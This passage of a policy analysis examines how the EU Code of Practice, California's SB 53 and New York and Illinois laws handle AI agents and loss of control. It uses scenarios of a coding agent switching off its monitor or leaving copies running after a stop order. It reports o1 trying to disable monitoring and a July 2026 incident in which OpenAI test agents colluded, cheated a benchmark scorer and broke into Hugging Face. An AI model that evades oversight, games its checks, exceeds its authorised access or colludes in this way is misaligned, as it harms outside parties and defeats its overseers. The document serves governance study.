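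During development, the provider must carry out simpler evaluations at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies. It could base them on the amount of computation used, the stage of training, or a change in the model's affordances. A laboratory worried about agents might test a model before first connecting it to the internet. Another might test after every tenfold increase in computation, so its model could go online between tests. Both choices are consistent with the Code's wording, although the AI Office could object to a poor justification.

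The Code of Practice requires a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market, and again after certain major changes. The company must also send the AI Office a report by the time of release, though this can be delayed by up to 15 business days. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The AI Office may therefore learn about months of internal use only after they have ended, and a company does not have to report on a model it never releases.

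The Code allows a company to use a model internally only if the risks are acceptable, but it does not require the company to finish the analysis needed to determine this before internal use begins. A cautious company would do the full assessment before giving an agent access to the company's own code, while another could rely on the simpler tests until shortly before the launch.

Security is the exception, because the commitments on it apply throughout a model's life. Appendix 4 requires safeguards against unauthorised access to the weights of unreleased models. It counts AI models as possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees and spies, and lists running models in sandboxes as one way to stop them copying themselves out. A company may substitute another measure that achieves the same purpose, which is to protect the model from theft, escape and sabotage. If an agent left its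 sandbox to break into another company's network but took no weights with it, it would cause a kind of harm that these measures prevent only as a side effect.

The AI Act's application before release is less certain. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reads this exemption as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, the Act could cover a company's everyday internal use of a finished model but not the training and testing beforehand. Apollo Research acknowledges that uncertainties remain for general-purpose models. The Code does not resolve them, because a voluntary text cannot extend the law. A signatory that breaks a commitment on testing during development weakens its claim to be following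 the Code, but it has broken the Act only if Article 55 applies at that stage.

### Assessing a coding agent that works for eight hours

Suppose a lab plans to sell a coding agent that works for up to eight hours without supervision. The agent runs on a new top-tier model, and it can use a command line and a web browser and start copies of itself. The web shop with the double charges will be one of thousands of customers.

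The laboratory must assess loss of control whether or not it thinks the danger is real. It must write scenarios, but it decides how many and how detailed they are. In one scenario, the agent detects that a monitoring program will end its session before the work is done, and switches the program off. In another, it starts a copy of itself on a rented server, which keeps running after the customer has pressed stop. One such event at the web shop would be a nuisance, but the behavior becomes a systemic risk if every customer's agent has the same tendency, or if the copies are hard to find and shut down.

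The Code helps most with the tests. It requires scaffolding that matches the expected use, so the laboratory has to let the agent work with a command line, a browser and extra copies of itself, for long enough to represent an eight-hour session. A questionnaire or a set of ten-minute tasks would not be enough. Good tasks would include some where the permitted route fails after several hours, and some where the agent is told to stop shortly before it finishes. The laboratory should test both the version it intends to sell and one with few or no safeguards, because the Code's definition of a model covers both.

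It then has to decide how many runs are enough. If the agent disobeys an order to stop with probability p in each run, the chance that n independent runs show no disobedience at all is:

(1 − p)^n

If an agent disobeyed 1% of stop orders, a laboratory would have about a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 100 test runs. It would need 299 runs to reduce that chance below 5%. At eight hours each, those runs would take almost 100 days one after another, or ten days with ten running at once. If customers later started 50,000 sessions a day and sent a stop order in one in a hundred of them, about five agents would disobey each day. The Code mentions sample size and statistical power as signs of sound testing and requires computing budgets that allow long and parallel runs, but it doesn't specify how rare a failure the tests must be able to detect.

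The agent might also behave well because it knows it is being tested. The Code sensibly requires the laboratory to minimise deception, but nobody has a reliable way to do this, and UK AISI had the same difficulty in its October replays. The laboratory could make its test environments more realistic, read the agent's reasoning and compare its conduct with records from real use. It must document how the tests differ from real conditions, then judge for itself how far to trust the tests.

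The laboratory next defines its tiers. It might put a model in the lowest tier if the model can't disable a monitoring program even when told to, in a middle tier if the model can do so in a simple environment, and in the highest if the model can also keep a copy of itself running against the efforts of a security team. These tiers are measurable, as the Code requires, but they describe only what the agent can do, and control also depends on what it tends to do. The Code allows tiers to include propensities but doesn't require it. A laboratory could use capability alone and treat every strong agent as dangerous, or it could add a measure of obedience and accept a strong agent that had behaved well in 299 tests. The second approach permits much more, but it relies much more heavily on tests that the agent may have recognised as tests.

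The laboratory must also estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It may express this as a probability or in words such as "unlikely" and "high". The Code requires an "appropriate" safety margin but gives no figure for it.

The Code leaves the choice of safeguards almost entirely to the laboratory. The laboratory could have a second model read each command before it runs, cut the agent off from most of the internet, require a person's approval before the agent starts a copy of itself, or limit sessions to two hours. The Code requires none of these. It also has no duty like SB 1047's to be able to stop the agent, although its definition of loss of control mentions shutting a model down. A laboratory with no working way to shut the agent down would struggle to justify calling the risk acceptable under the Code. This may have the same effect as a shutdown duty, but only if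 the AI Office reads the justification closely.

Suppose that six months after the agent goes on sale, the laboratory wants to extend its sessions to three days and connect it to customers' cloud accounts. The Code lists access to additional tools and more computation during use as examples of changes that can undermine the earlier assessment. If these changes do undermine it, the laboratory must repeat the assessment and update its report before it offers the new version. When a customer makes the connection, the duty to update also applies if the change in use is material, but only once the laboratory becomes aware of the change.

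### What critics want the AI Office to explain

In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, a May 2026 article for Tech Policy Press, Kathrin Gardhouse and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society argued that the EU's rules apply to agents in principle but fall short in practice. They cited recent failures, such as one in December 2025 when Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. They asked the AI Office to clarify three matters for providers of top-tier models.

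The Code doesn't fully settle how far a provider must foresee the agents that other companies will build on its model. It requires assessments to take account of the software around a model "as reasonably foreseeable", and Gardhouse and Oueslati ask exactly what this involves. Appendix 3.2 contains part of an answer, which their article doesn't discuss. Tests must match integrations that the provider plans or is considering for the model, and those already in use for similar models if the provider knows of them and can't exclude a similar use. A laboratory that sells a model to software firms in 2026 therefore has to test it as a coding agent, because such agents are well known. It is less clear what the Code requires for products that nobody has built yet, and how hard a provider must look for those that it doesn't know about.

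The Code has a bigger gap on their second question, about what adequate mitigation of loss of control looks like. It gives the maker of the eight-hour coding agent a demanding method for finding out whether the agent resists being stopped, but very little guidance on what to do if it does. Faroldi, who served on the Code's working group in 2024 and 2025, makes the same criticism more strongly. He says the Code has identified the problem of agents but still relies on methods suited to products that give one answer and stop. In his view, filtering a model's output can't prevent loss of control, because loss of control occurs when an agent gets around such filters.

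Faroldi's criticism goes a little too far. A filter that runs outside the agent's reach is harder to get around than one that depends on its cooperation, and a monitor can read eight hours of commands as a sequence instead of judging them one at a time. The Code's last example of a safeguard also includes defences against a model that undermines the other safeguards, but Faroldi is right that the Code gives no guidance on how to build them. He wants the next revision to separate safeguards for tools from safeguards for agents. For agents, it would require or encourage audits of whether their goals stay stable, tests of whole sequences of actions, and the rule-following designs he proposes for general agents. Testing sequences is practical now, and the Code's rules on scaffolding already point towards it. The other two proposals depend on research that hasn't yet produced reliable methods.

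Gardhouse and Oueslati finally ask who must deal with harm that arises only when agents interact. Suppose the web shop's agent asks a supplier's agent for a discount, the supplier's agent asks for evidence of other offers, and the two start routinely exchanging confidential prices. They may run on models from different companies, and each message may be harmless on its own. The Code tells each provider to consider collusion, poor coordination and conflict between models as possible sources of risk. But neither provider sees the whole conversation, and the only safeguard aimed at this problem is the optional example about agent ecosystems. The problem can arise even when the designers intend the agents never to interact, as in UK AISI's test of July 2026.

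The Future Society had proposed remedies before the Code was finished, in *Ahead of the Curve*, a June 2025 report by Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet. In a talk that April, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Staes-Polet explained that the Act imposes requirements on both the underlying model and the agent built around it. The report assigns measures to model providers, companies that build agents and companies that use them, and links each measure to articles of the Act. It gives model providers particular responsibility because they have the most expertise and resources. The podcast The Digital Transformation Playbook summarises the measures under four headings: risk assessment, transparency tools, technical controls and human oversight.

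This division of work would fill some of the gaps in the Code's treatment of the coding agent. The laboratory would test for loss of control and build in a way to stop the agent. The company that turns the model into a product could give each agent an identifier, so that a website could tell whose it was, and keep a log of its actions. The web shop would decide which changes need a person's approval. But the Code binds only the laboratory. For the other two companies, the proposals depend on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which don't apply yet and mostly don't cover coding agents.

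### The case for flexible duties

The European Commission maintains that the rules cover agents. In its answer on the subject, it cites parts of the Code including the entries on autonomy, long-horizon planning, tool access, human oversight and interaction with other AI models, and the rule on testing with scaffolding.

A broader defence is that general duties last longer than duties tied to a type of product. OpenAI built its browser agent into ChatGPT in July 2025, the month the Code appeared. A chapter written around browser agents might have specified confirmation buttons and lists of permitted websites, which would have been of little use a year later, when agents worked in groups on a command line. The duty to test models in line with their expected use has not needed amending. When customers began to run agents for hours, the required tests became longer too. The Code also includes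 an instruction to interpret it in light of its purpose, partly so that it stays relevant as the technology changes.

This argument is convincing for the tests but much weaker for safeguards against loss of control. Evaluators have ways to give a model tools and observe what it does, so for tests "state of the art" refers to practices that a company can copy and a regulator can check. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond what providers generally accept as best practice. Where researchers disagree about which safeguards work, a provider can pick the one that suits its product and cite a paper in support. The missing performance indicators would have been most useful for these safeguards. For example, an indicator might have required that an operator be able to halt every running copy of an agent within a set number of minutes, a rule that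 would apply equally well to browser agents, coding agents and later kinds of agent.

Flexible duties also demand more of the regulator, which has to judge each company's reasons instead of checking a list. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter asked the Commission to review it regularly, for instance every two years, to allow emergency updates in rare cases, and to issue continuous guidance on new developments. They supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and called for a team to follow technical trends, because nobody had that job. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, and warned that the Act's compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, which would leave the office much less time for each one.

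The Commission has since added detail to the Code without reopening its text. On 28 October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the commitment about who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The report includes priorities and a detailed checklist. A similar document on loss of control could state what evidence a provider needs before it lets an agent run unsupervised for eight hours, and which means of stopping the agent the AI Office expects the provider to have.

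## California's SB 53 of 2025

While the EU's experts drafted the Code of Practice, a group of academics in California advised on what should follow SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed. Their advice led to SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but lets them choose their methods. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

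### From the veto to a disclosure law

Newsom asked three people to lead the group: Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the group's conclusions on 17 June 2025 without supporting or opposing any bill. It started from an "evidence dilemma". Rules based on thin evidence may prove useless, but by the time the evidence is strong it may be too late to prevent the harm.

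The group proposed making companies produce more of the evidence, an approach it called "trust but verify". It reasoned that developers know the most about their own models, so the state should rely on their expertise and have others check their claims. The group recommended public disclosure of safety practices, outside assessments, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm. It also warned that disclosure alone often fails to make companies accountable.

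The report discussed agents only briefly. Bommasani and colleagues noted that since the veto agents had grown from single-task assistants into more autonomous systems, such as OpenAI's Operator, which could book a table or order groceries. They called the evidence that agents worked in practice "uneven and immature", and none of their recommendations dealt with agents separately.

A passage on models that evade supervision was more relevant to agents. In one test, OpenAI's o1 was led to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal, and it tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. Other models had tried to hack their test environment to win at chess. Bommasani and colleagues doubted that these results showed an immediate danger, but they concluded that oversight had to cover what companies do with models internally, as biosecurity rules cover research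 whether or not anyone releases the results.

Senator Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and on 9 July he expanded it based on the group's advice, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The final bill followed the "trust" half of the approach more closely than the "verify" half. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI laws, a duty to hire outside evaluators was added in July and removed before the final version.

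### Which models and companies

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

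Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. It must not punish certain whistleblowers or mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must write a safety framework and disclose risk assessments, and only they face the Act's civil penalties. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a very capable agent model without explaining to anyone how it would keep the agent under control.

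The working group had advised using training compute at most as a first filter, partly because models increasingly gain ability from the computation they use while running. It also considered general measures of company size a poor guide, since small firms can build influential models. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above California's threshold of 10^26 operations as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between that threshold and the lower European one.

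Such counts are uncertain because outsiders usually can't measure a company's training compute. Bommasani and colleagues cited an earlier AI rule in New York that had little effect because companies decided for themselves whether it applied. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the thresholds every year and consider whether outsiders could verify them, but only the legislature can adopt the changes.

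SB 53 doesn't mention agents or tools. But its definition of an AI model covers systems that vary in autonomy and whose outputs can "influence physical or virtual environments", nearly the same wording as the EU's definition of an AI system. A model therefore remains covered after someone connects it to a command line. The company that connects it has no duties under the Act unless it is itself a frontier developer, so with the web shop's coding agent, only the laboratory that trained the model would have duties.

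### Catastrophic risk

Most of the Act's duties depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of the model, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

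- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack or that, if a human had done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The clause on weapons fits the case of a chat assistant whose user intends harm. The other two clauses cover the model's own conduct and apply even if no one intended the result.

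The clause on unsupervised conduct applies only when an agent acts without "meaningful" human oversight. A court might well decide that an engineer who approves hundreds of commands an hour without reading them isn't providing meaningful oversight. If it decided otherwise, a company could avoid the clause by having someone approve every command unread.

The short list of crimes leaves out manslaughter, arson and every offence based on negligence. Suppose the water company's agent, which has permission to control the pumps, sets the wrong pressure and injures 60 people. The clause would probably not cover this accident, because using a system with permission is not a cyberattack and a person who made the same mistake would not be guilty of murder or assault. If the web shop's coding agent broke into the water company's network and did the same damage, the clause would apply, because a cyberattack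 counts even if it doesn't match a listed crime.

The clause on evading control requires neither a crime nor an absence of supervision, so it could cover some of the cases the list of crimes leaves out. If the pump agent ignored an operator's order to stop, it would have evaded its user's control, even if the laboratory could still have shut it down. According to CSIS, SB 53 was the first of the American state bills to name loss of control as a separate risk.

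The Act doesn't define "control", whereas the EU Code's definition lists directing, modifying and shutting down a model. It is also unclear whether an agent evades its user's control when it obeys instructions that an outsider has hidden in a web page. The user has lost control of the agent, but the agent may only have failed to distinguish the outsider's instructions from the user's.

The damage threshold greatly narrows both clauses. An agent that escapes its developer's control, copies itself to rented servers and runs there for a month poses a catastrophic risk under SB 53 only if it would foreseeably and materially contribute to 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Falls in a company's share price don't count towards the damage. Earlier versions of the bill set the casualty threshold at 100, so the legislature widened the definition in this respect.

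The words "single incident" matter especially for agents. If a fault in one model led coding agents at 100,000 small companies to destroy $20,000 of data each, the total would be $2 billion. A court would have to decide whether this was one incident or 100,000, and if it decided on 100,000, none of the damage would count. EU law handles this case better because it defines systemic risk partly by how a harm can spread through the companies that use a model.

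The threshold applies to the risk of harm, so a developer must take that risk into account before a disaster happens. But if a developer honestly concludes that its agent couldn't cause that much damage in a single incident, the Act requires no further assessment, even if the agent often wipes files or breaks into neighbouring machines.

The Act also excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. Every agent is a model combined with other software, so this exclusion will come up whenever an agent does serious damage. A laboratory could blame the permissions its customer had granted. That argument should fail if the model chose the harmful action, but it might succeed if the model made a harmless request that an ordinary program carried out wrongly.

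### The safety framework and the transparency report

A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards against that risk, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the response to critical safety incidents. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

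A framework is binding once the developer publishes it. A large developer that breaks its own framework can be penalized up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. Late amendments, listed in the California State Assembly's September 2025 analysis, lowered the maximum from $10 million.

This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise little. Suppose the laboratory with the eight-hour coding agent promises to order the agent to stop in 299 long test sessions before release. If it then ran only 50, the Attorney General could sue. A competitor that had promised "appropriate testing" could run 50 sessions, or five, without breaking its promise. Customers and journalists can compare the two documents and criticise the vaguer one, which may discourage some companies from being vague. The Act allows a company to weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes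 the change and a justification.

The framework must explain how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, but the Act doesn't require the developer to give the model tools during those tests. A developer could comply by describing a programme of written questions and carrying it out as described. The EU Code, by contrast, requires signatories to test a model with scaffolding that matches its expected use.

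The second document, the transparency report, is due by the time the developer makes a new frontier model available to others. It must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A company can put all this in the system card it publishes anyway.

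A substantially modified model needs a new report, but each developer defines "substantial" in its own framework. Connecting an existing model to a browser, or letting it work for three days instead of eight hours, could greatly change its risks without changing its weights. The developer's framework largely determines whether customers see a new assessment after such a change.

Developers may redact either document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

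### Internal use before release

SB 53 first applies to agents through its provisions on internal use. An agent that works on a laboratory's own code may be able to change the programs that monitor it.

The framework must therefore describe how the developer reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including those "resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms", a danger that no article of the EU AI Act describes as directly. o1 tried to do something close to this in the test that the working group cited.

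The Act doesn't say when internal use becomes extensive. A dozen researchers might give one agent access to everything, while 2,000 office staff use another only to write emails. "Extensive" fits the second case better, although the first is more dangerous. It is also unclear whether running a model in a test counts as internal use, because the Act's specific duties refer to "internal use" without defining it. The definition of catastrophic risk does cover development as well as use, so a risk that arises in testing can qualify.

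Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they give the office another reasonable schedule in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. According to the State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish assessments of the models they use internally.

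Because the summaries are confidential, companies may write more frankly about an agent that has learned to avoid its monitors. Confidentiality also leaves OES as the only outside reader. OES must review reports of critical safety incidents and publish anonymised findings from them every year, but the Act doesn't require it to do the same with the summaries. The Act also doesn't authorise OES to demand more information, inspect a laboratory or tell it to stop using a model.

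In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation worries that large developers will file these summaries every quarter "even when nothing has changed", and that the filings could become a formality. The flexible schedule answers part of this complaint, but the larger part remains, because a summary is useful only if someone at OES knows enough about agents to notice what it leaves out.

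SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies when they report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on the company's response. A programmer in another department who notices that an agent has switched off its logs doesn't have these protections, though California's general law still protects employees who report violations. Legislators removed contractors from the new rules shortly before the final vote.

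As a whole, these provisions begin to apply well before release, and earlier than most of the EU Code's reporting duties. They require a large developer to publish its position on agents that escape supervision and to act on it. The developer need not keep logs, restrict an agent's internet access or be able to turn it off. It could state that it lets agents work on its own systems without monitoring because it considers the risk low. It would comply if it held that belief in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

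### What remained of SB 1047

| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Compute threshold kept, cost test replaced |
| Models with tools added | Expressly covered as derivatives | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Harm from unsupervised conduct | "Limited" oversight; crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | "No meaningful" oversight; cyberattacks and four kinds of crime | Narrowed |
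| Evading control | Not a separate harm | One of three forms of catastrophic risk | Added |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion | Damage figure doubled, casualties specified |
| Shutdown | Developers and computing clusters must be able to stop a model | No duty | Dropped |
| Unreasonable risk | No use or release | No ban | Dropped |
| Internal use | Assessment first, except for training and reasonable evaluation | Published approach and confidential summaries | Weakened |
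| Outside audit | Every year | Developer states how far outsiders took part | Dropped |
| Penalty | Up to 10% of computing cost, later 30%, if harm occurred or was imminent | Up to $1 million per violation, with or without harm | Lower, but easier to impose |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on risk | Narrowed |

For agents, the most serious losses from the 2024 bill are the shutdown duty and the ban on unreasonable risk, taken together. Under SB 53, a developer that discovers its agent is resisting control must follow its own framework, which may or may not require it to stop. The shutdown duty was one of the most controversial parts of the 2024 bill, and CSIS found no such duty in the later bills it examined from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

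SB 53 also handles tools less well, because it lets developers decide whether to assess what happens once someone connects a model to other software.

SB 53 improves on SB 1047 in a few respects. It lists escape from control as a danger, applies to models that cost less than $100 million to train, and lets the Attorney General act when a developer breaks a promise, before anyone has been hurt.

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the largest models and ignored where they were used, yet he signed SB 53, which does the same. The legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies might become dangerous and need another law. Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 supports those who suspected in 2024 that scope wasn't his main objection to SB 1047. However, a narrow scope is easier to accept in a law that demands less, as SB 53 does, so his two decisions aren't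 necessarily inconsistent.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that legislators amend it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed a version that closely follows SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment repealed and replaced the original article.

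CSIS notes that the new text of New York's RAISE Act includes loss of control and uses California's casualty figure. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and makes large developers help pay for oversight, but left out audits and whistleblower protection. The law applies from 1 January 2027 to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

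Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in July 2026. It has much the same definitions and thresholds as SB 53 but stronger requirements. The main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other state had required, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Another is stronger internal reporting rights for whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

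The audit fixes one weakness of SB 53 by having someone outside the company check whether it keeps its promises. If a developer says it reads its agents' logs every day, an auditor can ask for a record of who read them. But the audit only checks compliance with the developer's own promises, so an auditor may have no grounds to object if a developer never promised to monitor its agents.

### Is disclosure enough?

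The best argument for SB 53 is that legislators in 2025 didn't know which safeguards for agents would work, and companies were revealing little about the ones they used. In 2024, major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks, on an index that Bommasani and colleagues cite. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) accordingly presented the Act as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures".

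*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report of 10 November, develops this defence after a year of experience, arguing that SB 53 eases the evidence dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It grants that previously hypothetical risks had by then been documented, including models that broke into outside databases. It calls the Act a "critical first step" and says that California still needs better ways to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and an answer to AI that automates its own development.

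Several of its contributors had helped shape the approach they were assessing. Singer was a lead writer of the working group's report, and Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, was one of the group's leaders. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a conservative think tank usually wary of regulation, also supports the approach. It calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

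Critics reply that the state has few ways to check what it receives. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The advocacy group quotes Newsom as saying the law "does a little, not enough". In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

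This criticism is right about verification. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers say the approach empowers public bodies to verify companies' claims, but SB 53 gives those bodies few tools to do so beyond lawsuits and whistleblowers. The evidence may also be hard to use, because each developer sets its own thresholds and chooses its own tests, even though the legislature's findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting". A reader therefore can't easily tell whose agent is more likely to resist an order to stop.

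Disclosure also reduces risk only if someone acts on it. A published framework can show that a laboratory has no way to halt its agents, but under SB 53 no official can require it to build one. The law's defenders expect later legislation to fill that gap. The delay between the evidence and that legislation is a considerable drawback of the policy, because in two years the technology moved from a model that clicked clumsily on a screen to agents that attack outside companies.

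Newsom has since moved closer to the critics' position. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to prepare stronger rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Developers would need a verified way to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

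Most of these proposals need new legislation. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Californian laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, and that an urgent bill needs a two-thirds vote. For now, no Californian law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

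## The July 2026 agent attack and California's reporting rule

SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when AI agents in an OpenAI security test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. No customer was using the agents, and nobody had told them to attack another company. California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) judged that the law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. The state later sued OpenAI under much older laws.

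### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI models can break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

Two reports dated 26 August describe what happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's own account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices and wrote an independent account for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

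About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and built a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents running on an internal research model did most of the damage, but some running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. In a July update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved. A duty that began only at release would therefore never have applied to the model mainly responsible.

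The agents were trying to pass a benchmark of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved before the attack. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from that unsolved group. Wijk and colleagues found that some tasks were impossible by mistake, and that agents stuck on them looked for a general way to fool the automatic scorer. The researchers think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions to copy. Many of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check their method too. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't do this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

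Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. OpenAI says one noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". It also says that when an agent hesitated over harming a real company, another told it within six minutes to go ahead.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and that its other customer-facing models, datasets and applications were unaffected. Nobody has reported an injury. From 13 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

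| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage, then rebuilds the affected service |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent |
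| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, which it connects to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Wijk and colleagues had good evidence of what the agents did, including about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. The three of them could not read all the material, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine, could redact non-public information, and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs from their review. Their report therefore contains much more information about what the agents did than about what OpenAI did.

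### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act defines four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm.

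| Kind of incident | Further condition | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | Known damage is far smaller |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported injury |
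| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce the deception | Disputed |

The clause on loss of control describes the event best, and the only reason it doesn't apply is that nobody was hurt. If the 700 agents had tampered with a machine and broken a worker's arm, OpenAI would have had to report it. Even copying every private file on Hugging Face would not have triggered this clause, and the clause on catastrophic harm would have applied only if the damage exceeded $1 billion.

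The conditions that trigger a report are strict, but the report itself requires little. Under the reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The report goes to the state in confidence. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that governments would presumably want this information before mass harm occurs. They also note that the New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident identically, so they would leave the same gap.

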